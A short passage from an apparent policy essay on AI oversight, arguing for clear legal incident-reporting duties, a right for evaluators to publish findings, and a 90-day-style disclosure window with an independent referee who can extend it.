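A legal duty also has to be clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, despite the European Union's reporting rules. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the rules cover may be part of the reason.

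Researchers also need a right to publish, since the US testing centre has stopped releasing its reports on particular AI systems and Anthropic removed important evidence from METR's assessment. But publication can let attackers read about a weakness before the company has fixed it. Computer security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they disclose it, and a government could put a similar limit in its grant contracts. Some weaknesses in AI models may take much longer to fix, so an independent referee would need the power to extend the deadline, and should publish the reason for each extension.
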